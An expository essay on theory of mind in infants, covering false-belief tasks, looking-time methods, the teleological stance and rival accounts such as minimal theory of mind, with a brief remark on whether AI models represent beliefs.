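# Reading goals versus attributing beliefs in infants and AI systems

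## Goals, beliefs and how the two can be told apart

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict or explain what they do. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over how early children acquire it, and AI researchers now argue over whether their models have it. Both questions are hard to settle because an observer can often predict what someone will do without considering that person's mental states.

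Suppose a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves them to a shelf while she is out. She comes back wanting to drive to work. If we consider only her goal of getting the keys and where they really are, we would predict that she goes to the shelf. If we also consider what she believes, we would predict the drawer, since nobody has told her about the move. In other versions of the story, she watches the move through the doorway, or her husband put the keys on the shelf in the first place and she never knew where they were.

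| Case | Prediction from her goal and the real location | Prediction from her goal and her belief |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the move | Shelf | Shelf |
| She did not see the move | Shelf | Drawer |
| She never knew where the keys were | Shelf | Nowhere in particular: she hunts around or asks |

If she saw the move, the two methods give the same prediction. Most cases in daily life are like this, since people generally know where their keys are. An observer who never considers beliefs will therefore predict ordinary actions well, and even a thousand correct predictions will not reveal whether the observer considers them. The predictions differ only when belief and reality differ. The woman who missed the move provides the clearest test, because each method then predicts a “definite place” and the two places are different. The woman who never knew the location is a weaker test. She may try the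 shelf first by luck, and an observer can predict her actions correctly just by noticing that she lacks information, without attributing a false belief to her.

A goal is the end state that an action is for, here having the keys in hand. An observer can identify it without treating it as something in the woman's mind. A belief is her representation of how things are, and it guides what she does even if it is false. "Epistemic state" is the wider term for whatever someone knows, does not know or believes about the facts, so it includes not knowing where the keys are. An observer makes a mentalistic attribution when they explain an action by ascribing mental states to the agent, for example by saying that the woman walks to the drawer because she wants her keys and thinks they are in there. Some psychologists hold that infants can do without such attributions and take a "teleological stance",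 relating an action only to an end state and to the real constraints of the situation.

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff published a paper asking whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that correct predictions of ordinary actions would not settle the question. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates the point with chocolate in a basket. An onlooker who knows the chocolate is there, and sees someone searching for food, may expect the searcher to try the basket simply because that is where the chocolate is. The commentators wanted a false-belief test, in which the agent's belief and reality predict different actions.

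### The spoken false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where he will look. The study's abstract is reproduced in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. The study gave children aged three to nine two stories of this kind each. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location only about a fifth of the time.

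The usual figure of "around four" rests on *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), which combined 178 studies. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and a year later about three quarters of the time. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would score 50%, and the youngest children were therefore not guessing. They tended to say that Maxi would go to where the chocolate really was, which is the answer a child would reach by combining his goal with the chocolate's real location. Young children were wrong about their own past beliefs as often as they were about other people's. In the task that tests this, a child says that a crayon box holds crayons, finds candies inside, and is then asked what they had thought before the box was opened.

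Bloom and German caution against concluding from the false-belief task that three-year-olds can read goals but cannot yet ascribe beliefs, because the task requires more than a grasp of belief. The child has to follow two characters, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where he should. Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks that involve no false belief. For example, when an experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it, and asks what the photograph shows, they tend to answer incorrectly.

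Wellman and colleagues answered part of this objection. If clumsy tasks were hiding an understanding that young children already had, better tasks should shrink or remove the difference between ages. Presenting the switch as a deliberate trick on the character, for instance, nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. But it helped children of all ages about equally, and they still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older. The change at around four is therefore well established for the spoken task. It is less clear why three-year-olds fail. Bloom and German think that success is informative, but that failure need not reveal much about a child's concepts.

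### Predicting what a belief causes, and representing the belief

An observer's correct prediction that the woman will go to the drawer does not show that the observer represented her belief. The right answer does depend on her belief, since she would have gone elsewhere had she believed something else. But a person can predict that a kettle will click off when it boils without ever having heard of thermostats, even though the click depends on one.

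An observer can predict that the woman will look in the drawer without attributing a belief to her, in at least two ways. The first is to apply the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which links what she saw directly to what she will do. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that researchers who doubt that infants understand belief have used this rule to explain results that seem to show otherwise. The second is to treat seeing as knowing. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* raises this possibility about children who seem to pass. The woman missed the move, so she does not know where the keys are. If the observer also assumes that people who do not know get things wrong, the observer will predict that she looks in the wrong place, which must be the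 drawer if there are only two places. With a third hiding place, this reasoning no longer singles out the drawer, which is one reason the details of a test matter.

A belief can have many sources and many effects, and the ability to predict any of the effects from any of the sources would be evidence that an observer represents the belief. The woman may think the keys are in the drawer because she put them there, because her husband said so on the phone, or because she heard the drawer rattle. If she thinks so, she will go to the drawer, send her son there if he asks for the keys, and be surprised if she finds it empty. An observer who relies on rules needs a separate rule for each pairing of source and effect, so four sources and five effects require twenty rules. An observer who represents the belief needs only nine links, four from the sources to the belief and five from the belief to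 the effects.

Wimmer and Perner ran roughly this kind of check. After asking where the boy would look, they continued the story: he now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. The boy wrongly thinks the object is still in the first place, so if he wants to deceive his rival, he will name the second place, where it really is. If he wants to help his friend, he will name the first place, where it no longer is. Someone who considered only his goal and the object's real location would predict the reverse in both cases. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also got these questions right 85% of the time. A rule about where people search does not cover what a liar will say, so this is better evidence for a represented belief than the search question alone. It is still not proof, because someone could always add a rule for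 lying. But each new kind of case that an observer handles makes it less believable that they are relying on a collection of separate rules.

There are also possibilities between a full theory of mind and a list of rules. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, complains that most interpreters of the evidence sort every capacity into one or the other, which he calls "surely a false alternative". An observer might, for example, track whether the woman knows where her keys are, which is an epistemic state, without being able to represent her as wrong about where they are.

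### Asking infants who cannot answer

None of this helps directly with infants, who cannot follow a story about Maxi or say where he will look. Researchers instead measure where infants look and for how long.

Habituation is the oldest of the techniques. Researchers show an infant the same thing repeatedly until the infant's looking time drops to a preset level. They then alternate it with something new. If the infant looks longer at the new thing, the infant can tell the two apart.

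The violation-of-expectation method, which dates from the 1980s, treats longer looking at an event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the experiment that began it. Five-and-a-half-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In one test event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the other, it swung through the full half circle. The infants looked longer at the impossible full swing, although a preference for new movement alone would have made them look longer at the shorter one.

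To apply the method to the keys, researchers would let an infant watch the keys being moved and the woman coming back, then show the woman reaching to the shelf on one trial and to the drawer on another. An infant who expects her to act on her belief should look longer when she reaches to the shelf, while an infant who expects her to reach where the keys really are should look longer when she reaches to the drawer.

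Stahl and Kibbe (2022) say that thousands of studies have used the method, and defend it as an important tool. Critics have long suspected that it picks up noise, or only a preference for new sights. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested both suspicions in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, which covers 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. They also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were visually new but otherwise unsurprising than at the last of the familiar ones. If the response to unexpected events were only a response to visual novelty, the same factors should affect both. But habituating infants beforehand was associated with a larger response to new sights and with no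 difference in the response to unexpected events. One check for publication bias found signs that weak results were missing and another found none, so 2.1 seconds may be somewhat too high. The effect looks real, but it doesn't show what the infants' expectation consists of. Margoni and colleagues, who firmly support the method (one of them, Baillargeon, helped to create it), accept that researchers must rule out simpler explanations each time before they credit infants with the expectation they set out to test.

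Anticipatory-looking studies measure a viewer's prediction by recording where they look before the agent acts. The woman comes in and pauses, and an eye-tracker records whether the infant looks at the drawer or the shelf. This removes one worry about looking time, that the infant makes sense of the reach only after seeing it. But infants often don't look ahead at all. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, only 54% of the 25-month-olds who remained in the analysis looked to the right place even in a warm-up trial, where nobody had a false belief and a goal reader would have succeeded. When so many infants fail the warm-up, a failure on the false-belief test is hard to interpret.

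The two looking methods can also give different results. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds' looking times showed that they had registered which object an agent was after, but children did not look to that object ahead of the action until age three. A null result with one method is therefore weak evidence that infants lack the expectation.

Whichever method researchers use, a pattern of looking is distinct from its explanation. Lavelle's *Growth From Uncertainty* separates the two by calling the pattern the "anticipation phenomenon", in which infants look ahead to where an agent will act if she acts in line with her psychological states. Whether infants do this when the agent has a false belief is still disputed, after several failed attempts to replicate well-known results. If they do, they might be attributing a belief to her or merely tracking a regularity in how people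 behave.

Infants who predict people's actions well may represent only an end state and the layout of the room when they read someone's goal, or they may also represent a person who wants and believes things. Similarly, an AI model that predicts people's goals and actions well may or may not represent what they believe. As with the keys, its correct predictions about people whose beliefs are true cannot show whether it does.

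## The teleological stance: explaining actions without mental states

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that an observer could interpret actions from end states and physical surroundings alone. They wanted to explain an experiment in which one-year-olds watched a cartoon circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the circle kept jumping than if it took the straight path. Adults tend to say that the circle wants to reach the other one and thinks the barrier is solid. Csibra and Gergely (1998) argue in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants could expect the straight path without attributing desires or beliefs to the circle.

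### Three elements and a rule

In a teleological explanation, the observer relates the agent's action, the end state that follows, and the constraints of the situation, such as a barrier in the way. The end state explains the action only if the action is "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the constraints allow. Csibra and Gergely first called this the principle of rational action. In later work they mostly write about efficiency, meaning that the agent uses the available means that takes the least effort. Jumping over a barrier to reach the other circle meets this condition. If the barrier stands behind the circle instead, the circle could reach the other one by a straight path, so the observer has no reason to think that it jumped in order to get there.

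Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, gives an everyday version of the test. We can tell whether someone is doing something to achieve a goal by asking whether we would expect them to do it when the goal doesn't require it. People pull corks to get at wine, so we don't expect them to uncork an empty bottle, or to open a full one when every glass on the table is already full.

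Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by something that comes after it, and we accept the answer because crossing is a sensible way to get there. "It wanted to be on the other side" looks like an ordinary causal explanation because it mentions a state that the chicken was in beforehand. But we judge it as we judged the first answer, by whether crossing the road makes sense for a chicken that wants to be on the other side, rather than by whether the chicken could have crossed without the desire. Csibra and Gergely conclude that every explanation in terms of desires contains a teleological explanation.

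### Working out the missing element

Because the rule connects the three elements, an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a 2003 talk to roboticists, Gergely describes this as filling in whichever part of the explanation the observer cannot see.

An observer who knows an agent's goal and constraints can predict a new action. Suppose a woman usually walks around an armchair to reach a shelf. If someone takes the armchair away, we expect her to walk straight to the shelf, even if we have never seen her do so. The infants who expected the circle to stop jumping would have made this kind of inference.

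An observer can infer an agent's goal from the action and the constraints, even if the agent never reaches it. The goal of someone twisting a corkscrew into a cork is presumably an open bottle, because twisting would be an efficient way to achieve that. One-year-olds appear to make a similar inference when they see a large ball follow a small one and detour around a gap too narrow for it. They expect the large ball to catch the small one, though they have never seen it do so.

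An observer who knows an action and its goal can infer a constraint they can't see. If a friend starts twisting a corkscrew into a bottle, we assume the bottle has a cork. In an experiment with infants, a ball jumps while passing behind a screen, and one-year-olds look longer if the screen then lifts to show no obstacle. As Csibra points out, no law of physics requires an obstacle there. The infants would have no reason to expect one unless they assumed the ball was moving efficiently.

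This last inference fails if the agent is mistaken. Suppose someone moved the woman's keys from the drawer to the shelf while she was out. An observer who doesn't know where the keys are, and sees her walk straight to the drawer, will wrongly conclude that they are in it.

### Shortest paths and other costs

The psychologist Paul Harris suggested a simpler explanation to Gergely. In the early experiments the efficient action was always the shortest route, so perhaps infants merely expect things to take the shortest path.

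Csibra and Gergely reply in *Teleological understanding of actions*, a 2013 chapter, that this alternative still requires infants to identify a goal, because a path can only be the shortest one to a particular place or object. They also deny that infants care only about distance. One-year-olds expected a shape to take a longer detour when the direct route would have meant squeezing through a narrow gap, and other infants treated a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient. The squeezing evidence is the more useful of the two replies because it shows infants ranking the longer route as better.

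To compare the effort of different actions accurately, an infant would have to know a good deal about muscles, weight and energy. Csibra and Gergely think that infants use rough substitutes for this knowledge. They can compare the lengths of paths, they know that solid objects block movement, and they can tell a few steps from many. They add knowledge about bodies as they watch people and learn to move around themselves. Until then they should make mistakes, and Csibra and Gergely cite a study in which infants seemed to expect an arm to make a biologically impossible movement because it was the most direct.

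The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has looked for cases in which efficiency picks out the wrong goal. In his lecture notes *Pure Goal Ascription*, someone carries a cup to the sink when throwing it would have taken less energy. An observer who considers only effort will conclude that the person wasn't trying to get the cup into the sink, so the observer must also consider the chance of success. Side effects are another problem. If I walk across a room to stand next to you, I also use energy and get further from where I started, and walking is an efficient way to do those things too. Butterfill suggests considering only outcomes that agents of that kind typically find desirable. That helps, but the observer must then know something about what such agents tend to want, even without ascribing a desire to this one.

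Butterfill thinks the most serious problem is a mismatch in skill. The principle works only if the observer is about as good at judging efficiency as the agent is at achieving it. A chess beginner watching a grandmaster will see many moves that seem to serve no purpose. Rough substitutes such as path length may be good enough for circles and barriers, but they will be less reliable for skilled actions.

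### Why the observer need not consider minds

To predict that the woman will go to the shelf, an observer needs one fact about the present, that the keys are on the shelf, and one possible future, in which she has them in her hand. Csibra and Gergely's central claim is that teleological reasoning uses such real and possible states of affairs. Someone who explains her action mentalistically uses the same information but treats it as the contents of her mind, as her *belief* that the keys are on the shelf and her *desire* to have them in her hand. In Csibra's scheme, constraints correspond to beliefs, goals to desires and actions to intentions.

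As long as her beliefs are true, this translation doesn't change any prediction, and it takes more work. It becomes worthwhile when the observer has learned about her mind from some other source. If you know that a man dislikes wine and you see him opening a bottle, you can infer that he means to offer it to someone else. Csibra notes that none of the experiments he reviews on infants' goal reading required this kind of inference.

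The infant still has to represent the end state, which does not yet exist. But the infant can represent this possible future without attributing to the agent a representation that might be wrong. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults usually predict what people will do without considering their mental states, and consider them only if they have reason to suspect that someone's beliefs differ from the facts.

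### From real constraints to believed ones

In 1998 Csibra and Gergely considered four ways teleological explanation might relate to mentalistic explanation. The two could be unrelated, or teleological explanations could be shortened mentalistic ones. Teleological explanation could also develop out of mentalistic explanation, or mentalistic explanation out of teleological. They argued for the last possibility, that children start with teleological explanations and build mentalistic ones on top of them.

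Csibra and Gergely found it implausible that the two kinds of explanation are unrelated, since anyone who accepts one answer about the chicken will usually accept the other, and since we often work out what people want by seeing what their actions would efficiently achieve. They took more seriously the idea that goal reading is a shortened form of theory of mind, and admitted that their own data did not rule it out. Infants might already have a theory of mind but skip the step of ascribing beliefs, because beliefs are usually true. They proposed testing this with children with autism, who have specific difficulties with tasks that require mental attribution. If goal reading depended on theory of mind, these children should have trouble with the jumping circle too. Nobody had run that test in 1998, but Csibra reported five years later that people with autism attribute goals to animated shapes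 in the same way as typical children. This is good evidence that people can read goals even when they have difficulty attributing mental states, but it doesn't establish which ability develops first.

They relied mainly on age to argue against the view that teleology develops out of mentalistic explanation. They had found that infants read goals at nine months, whereas the earliest signs of mentalistic explanation they knew of came from children of two or three.

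On Gergely and Csibra's proposal, the teleological explanation fails for the woman who walks to the drawer, because the keys are on the shelf and going to the drawer is an inefficient way to get them. The child could give up the assumption that she acts efficiently. Alternatively, the child could keep it by imagining a situation in which the keys *are* in the drawer and attributing that situation to her, as something she had in mind before she set off. Going to the drawer is then efficient given what she believes. The child has replaced the constraints with beliefs and the end state with a desire, but the rule that connects them is unchanged. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) call the infant's principle "identical" to the rationality principle that guides later reasoning about minds.

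They compare this step to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which made it possible to take the square root of any real number. Mathematicians who know about imaginary numbers still write 5, not 5 + 0*i*, when they add up a bill. Similarly, a child who has acquired the idea of belief can go on ignoring beliefs that match reality, but has to learn when to stop ignoring beliefs.

Reasoning about beliefs gives a child more ways to influence people. If a woman is going to a drawer for her keys, a child who thinks only about goals and constraints can change what she does by changing the room, for example by blocking her way. A child who also thinks about her beliefs can tell her that the keys have moved.

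The hypothesis is more specific about what changes than about how it changes. Csibra and Gergely call the imagined situation a "theoretical invention" of the child's, but they say little about what enables a child to invent it.

### What the account leaves open about infants and belief

In their 2013 chapter, Csibra and Gergely deny that their theory implies infants are unable to attribute representational mental states, such as beliefs. They write that when infants show they understand actions teleologically, this "does not tell us whether it is based on mental attribution or not". They cite evidence that seven-month-olds register what others believe, and that infants in their second year use this to interpret actions. They were unsure whether infants under one could combine the two abilities by judging how efficient an action is given what the agent believes.

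This concession weakens one of the arguments from 1998. Researchers have found goal reading at about six months, so if infants ascribe beliefs at seven months, mentalistic understanding no longer arrives a year or more later. The order of development that Csibra and Gergely proposed could still be right, but the ages would no longer support it if the early belief results hold up. The claim that goal reading does not *require* belief attribution is unaffected, because it rests on the inputs the computation needs.

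### Learned associations and the observer's own motor planning

Teleological reasoning is only one of several ways to identify a goal. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) describe goal reading as an inverse problem, in which the evidence fits many answers and the observer needs a further assumption to choose among them. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, measure the water or have a drink. One such assumption is that the action is efficient, and Csibra and Gergely discuss two others.

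An observer can rely on learned associations between actions and their effects, assuming that an action has the same goal as when they last saw it. This is fast and works well for routines. It fails for new actions, and the observer can't use it to tell which of several familiar effects is the goal. For example, running often makes people sweat, but someone running towards a bus stop is probably trying to catch the bus.

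An observer can also use their own motor planning to work out what goal they would have if they were moving like the agent. This assumes that the agent's body and preferences are like the observer's. The approach can handle new situations because the observer can plan around whatever is in the way. It shouldn't work for agents with very different bodies, or for actions that the observer can't perform.

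Some evidence suggests that young infants depend on their own motor abilities to understand other people's reaches. Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things, seemed to see these reaches as goal-directed only after playing in "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) challenges the idea that such experience is necessary. Based on five experiments with 117 infants, it argues that young infants already see reaching as purposeful but are open-minded about which goal a given reach serves.

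Csibra and Gergely expect people to use all three methods together. An association can supply a quick guess, which teleological reasoning then checks. Reasoning about efficiency is slower, but it is the most useful method when the goal is new. In one of their examples, a friend pours your coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the other cup, and repeats this several times. You have never seen anyone do this and would not do it yourself. It makes sense once you notice that the coffee, which was too hot to drink, has cooled.

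A correct guess about another person's familiar action is therefore weak evidence of which method an infant used. Experiments with jumping circles are informative partly because infants have no obvious way to plan a circle's movements with their own bodies, and they have not seen the circle take the straight path.

### Tracking a goal and representing it as a goal

*Pure Goal Ascription* gives the example of Ayesha, who breaks an egg on purpose, and Beatrice, who drops hers by accident on the way to the kitchen. The two events look similar and have the same result, but only Ayesha's action had breaking the egg as its goal. An observer who only pairs actions with outcomes will treat both alike. To read goals, the observer must be sensitive to the fact that Ayesha's action was *directed* at its outcome.

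Butterfill (2019), in *Goals and targets*, thinks that an observer can track a goal without representing the outcome as a goal. By his definition, a process tracks a goal if how it unfolds depends, and not by accident, on whether the outcome is the goal of the action. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor representation in goal ascription*, distinguish two ways of doing this. The observer may represent the action, the outcome and the relation between them, and so have something like the thought "she is doing this in order to get that". Or the observer may represent the outcome but not the relation, as long as some process ensures that the represented outcome is in fact the goal.

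Butterfill describes how such a process could work. A goal reader reverses the order of planning, starting from the means and looking for an outcome to which it would be the best means. When we watch someone reach, our motor system may represent several possible outcomes at once and start planning for each, as if we were going to act ourselves. Each plan creates expectations about how the hand will move. If the hand moves differently, the representation of that outcome weakens. The outcome whose representation survives will usually be the goal, and the observer can identify it without representing that the reach is *for* anything.

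This observer would still conform to the principle of efficiency, so Butterfill treats the teleological stance as a description of *what* a goal reader computes and leaves open *how*. In *The Developing Mind* (2020), he accepts that someone who reasoned explicitly from Csibra and Gergely's principles could reliably identify goals without considering minds, and adds that infants might get the same results through motor processes. Clarke similarly argues in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that we identify some goals through fast, automatic processes like those of perception rather than through reasoning.

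Csibra and Gergely go further, writing that infants relate a behaviour to an end state as a means to a goal, which suggests that infants represent the relation itself. Longer looking at a pointless jump does not establish that they do. Infants might look longer because the jump conflicts with an explanation they had formed, or because a planning process had led them to expect a different movement.

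On the other hand, motor planning is a poor explanation of how infants read the goals of circles. Butterfill suggests that in such cases they may track only a target, the object a movement is directed at, without registering what the agent is trying to do with it. Adults can pick out a "wolf" circle chasing a "sheep" circle on a crowded screen, apparently through vision alone, and infants may have a similar ability. This is a guess, and some evidence does not fit it easily. Adults detect the wolf only if it heads fairly directly for its prey, whereas infants make sense of jumps and detours around barriers. Infants also seem to infer obstacles they can't see, and no research so far suggests that visually detecting a chase would lead them to do that. Of the results Csibra and Gergely cite, this one is the hardest to explain without supposing that infants represent what the jump was for.

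Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly tried to show how infants could ascribe goals without relating them to any other psychological states. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible goal attribution in early mindreading*, consider that attempt inadequate. Butterfill and Apperly (2016) responded in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* by sketching an account of goal ascription that they think avoids such relations.

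## Rival accounts of infants who seem to track beliefs

Goal reading alone predicts that the woman who missed the move will go to the shelf, where her keys are. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds instead expect someone in her position to search the object's old location. The infants watched an object move from one box to another while an agent was away. When she came back, they looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the object than if she reached into the empty one. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed success. Even if the findings are real, there are at least seven explanations for them.

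### Early mentalism

The most direct explanation is that infants attribute a false belief to the agent. The psychologist Alan Leslie argued for something like this long before 2005. He reasoned that because mental states are invisible, children could hardly begin to learn about them unless the brain already had a way of picking them out. He proposed that a specialised mechanism does this and matures in the first two years. Part of his evidence was that 18-month-olds who understand that someone is pretending have to keep the pretence apart from the facts, much as anyone who understands a false belief has to keep the belief apart from the facts.

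In *False-belief understanding in infants*, Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) propose two subsystems. The first operates from the first months of life and handles goals, knowledge and ignorance. If an infant sees an object that the agent cannot see, this subsystem blocks out the extra information, and the infant predicts the agent's action from what is left. The second seems to operate by the second year. It lets the infant hold in mind a separate version of the scene that includes the agent's mistake. If the agent wrongly believes her keys are in a drawer, the infant expects her to go to the drawer.

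On this view, infants still need the principle of efficiency. In *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) propose that infants infer the agent's mental states and then work out what it would be rational for her to do given those states. In Csibra and Gergely's original account, infants apply the same principle to the real situation. In *Toward a Mentalistic Account of Early Psychological Reasoning*, Luo and Baillargeon argue that even young infants consider how the agent represents a scene, including when her view of it is less complete than their own.

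Researchers who think infants attribute beliefs have to explain why three-year-olds say that Maxi will look for his chocolate where it really is, not where he left it. Baillargeon and colleagues answer that a child who is asked this question must consult their representation of Maxi's belief to choose an answer and suppress the answer suggested by their own knowledge, while an infant who merely watches has to do neither. If they are right, toddlers watching an adult take a similar test should look longer if the adult gives the same wrong answer as the three-year-olds.

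An existing result is awkward for this explanation. Young children still perform at chance when the experimenter takes the object away altogether, even though they don't know where it is and so have little to suppress. Baillargeon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing an answer and predict that practice might help. They may be right, but if they can attribute a failure to either suppression or choosing an answer, few failures will count against their account, which makes their prediction about practice important.

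Rakoczy also points out that children start to pass a range of spoken tasks at about the same age, and that those who pass one tend to pass the others. The tasks look very different, but all of them require the child to represent how someone else represents the world. Acquiring a new concept at around four would explain why children start to pass them together. Early mentalists can reply that the tasks also share demands on language and self-control. That reply would be hard to defend if infants consistently predicted what people with true beliefs would do, but failed an equally undemanding looking task in which the belief was false.

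Early mentalism remains a common interpretation. The 2025 review *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* treats the infant studies as evidence that children represent true and false beliefs, mostly from the second year.

### Enhanced teleology

Zawidzki (2011), in *How to Interpret Infant Socio-Cognitive Competence*, thinks that infants can pass these tests without leaving the teleological stance. They only need to include the information an agent has had access to among the constraints on her action. They can keep track of this information through behavioural cues, such as where she was looking. They then work out what it would be sensible for her to do, given her goal and that information, without supposing that anything inside her causes her to do it.

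Much of Zawidzki's case concerns an experiment by Scott and Baillargeon (2009) with two toy penguins that looked the same, except that one could be separated into two pieces. Eighteen-month-olds repeatedly watched a woman put a key inside the two-piece penguin and join its halves. Then, while she was away, an experimenter joined the halves and put the two-piece penguin under a clear cover and the one-piece penguin under an opaque cover. When the woman came back with her key, infants looked longer if she reached for the clear cover than for the opaque one. Scott and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to mistake the visible penguin for the one-piece penguin, and to infer that the two-piece penguin was under the opaque cover.

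Zawidzki objects that the woman had no good reason to make this mistake. She had joined the halves several times, so she knew the two-piece penguin could look whole and should have thought it might be under either cover. The infants had watched her join them but seemed to ignore it. This would be odd if they were ascribing lasting beliefs to her, but makes sense if they considered only what she had seen in the last few moments. The objection has some force, but the two-piece penguin had started every earlier trial in pieces, so the woman might reasonably have expected the same again.

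Zawidzki reinterprets a helping experiment in a similar way. An adult puts a toy in a box, someone moves it to a second box, and the adult then struggles to open the first, which is now locked. If the adult missed the move, 18-month-olds tend to fetch the toy from the second box. If the adult saw it, they tend to help open the first. Zawidzki suggests that infants assume by default that the adult wants the toy. On his account, they suppose that the adult now wants something else only when the adult saw the move and still pulls at the empty box, because that behavior is strange.

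Evidence that infants take account of something the agent learned much earlier would count against enhanced teleology, since Zawidzki thinks their tracking is confined to the present situation. It is also unclear how far the account avoids saying that infants attribute beliefs. To predict that the woman will go to the drawer, an infant must register that she missed the move and base the prediction on her outdated information. Information that can be false and that determines what she does is much like a belief, even if the infant does not think of it as lasting or as located in the woman's head.

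### Teleology in perspective

Josef Perner, who helped to design the Maxi test, and the philosopher Johannes Roessler start from reasons for action. A project description from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) gives the example of Max, who wants some chocolate and knows it is in a drawer. The fact that it is there gives him an objective reason to go to the drawer. If someone has since removed it, his belief that it is there still gives him a subjective reason to go.

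On this account, young children consider only objective reasons. They expect people to do what the facts give them reason to do, so they say that Max will go to where the chocolate is now. Older children can ask what he *would* have reason to do if the chocolate were still in the drawer. They reason about chocolate and drawers as before, but within Max's view of the situation. Csibra and Gergely had said little about how children come to attribute an imagined situation to someone. Perner and Roessler propose that children do this by counterfactual reasoning, which means working out how things would be if some fact were different.

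*The practical other* presents teleology in perspective as a better description of common sense than its rivals. According to simulation theory, for example, we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their position and introspecting on what we would then think. Teleology in perspective requires no such introspection, because the child thinks about the reasons that a situation provides, which are the same for everyone in it.

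If children use counterfactual reasoning to answer questions about false beliefs, they should make the same mistakes on both kinds of question. Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, tested this in two experiments with participants aged three to fourteen. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at .56 and .73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations like these could arise simply because older children are better at both. Stronger evidence is that children tended to give the same answer to both questions, in tasks designed so that counterfactual reasoning would lead to recognisable answers about belief. Evidence that children regularly pass false-belief tests while failing well-matched counterfactual questions would count against the account.

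The account fits the spoken tasks well, but it implies that the infants who seem to pass must be doing something other than attributing beliefs. Priewasser and colleagues explained the helping experiment teleologically and reported new results that they took to refute the mentalistic explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* describes their case as "two-tiered" because it has these two parts. Perner had already proposed a different explanation for infants' looking, that infants follow rules about behaviour.

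### Minimal theory of mind

Someone who has never heard of toxins can avoid poisonous food by avoiding food that smells bad. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask whether "belief has something like an odour", something simpler that an observer could track instead. They construct such a substitute in steps, starting with an observer who can represent only behaviour.

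1. The observer groups bodily movements by the outcome they serve, so that walking to the drawer and opening it belong together.
2. The observer notes which objects an agent *encounters*. An agent encounters an object if it is near enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. Someone who has never encountered an object cannot act with the goal of getting it.
3. The observer notes where the agent most recently encountered the object. The agent then *registers* the object at that place. To succeed in getting it, she must register it where it really is.
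4. If she registers it somewhere else, she will act as if it were there.

With the third step, an observer can predict that the woman will fail to get her keys, but not where she will go. This is enough to explain some animal behaviour. For example, a subordinate chimpanzee was more likely to go for food if someone had moved it while a dominant rival could not see. The chimpanzee only needed to expect the rival to fail to find the food. With the fourth step, the observer can predict that the woman will go to the drawer. The 15-month-olds in the 2005 experiment seemed to make this kind of prediction.

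Butterfill and Apperly claim only that infants could reason in this way, not that they do. They also suggest why such a system might have evolved or developed. Reasoning about beliefs takes effort because beliefs can concern anything and combine in endless ways, yet adults sometimes seem to track what others believe automatically. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues therefore distinguish an efficient system that infants share with adults from a flexible one that develops late.

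### Why mistakes about identity are different

Registration relates an agent to an object and a place, but does not include how the agent thinks of the object. Suppose the woman's neighbour Anna writes novels as Vera Holt, and the woman does not know that they are the same person. She sees Anna go into the library.

- She believes that Anna is in the library, and Anna is Vera Holt. It does *not* follow that she believes Vera Holt is in the library.
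- She registers Anna in the library, and Anna is Vera Holt. It *does* follow that she registers Vera Holt in the library.

The second inference is valid for the same reason that anyone standing to the left of Anna is standing to the left of Vera Holt. If the woman now goes to a bookshop hoping to find Vera Holt, an observer who represents the woman's beliefs can make sense of the trip, but one who tracks only registrations cannot.

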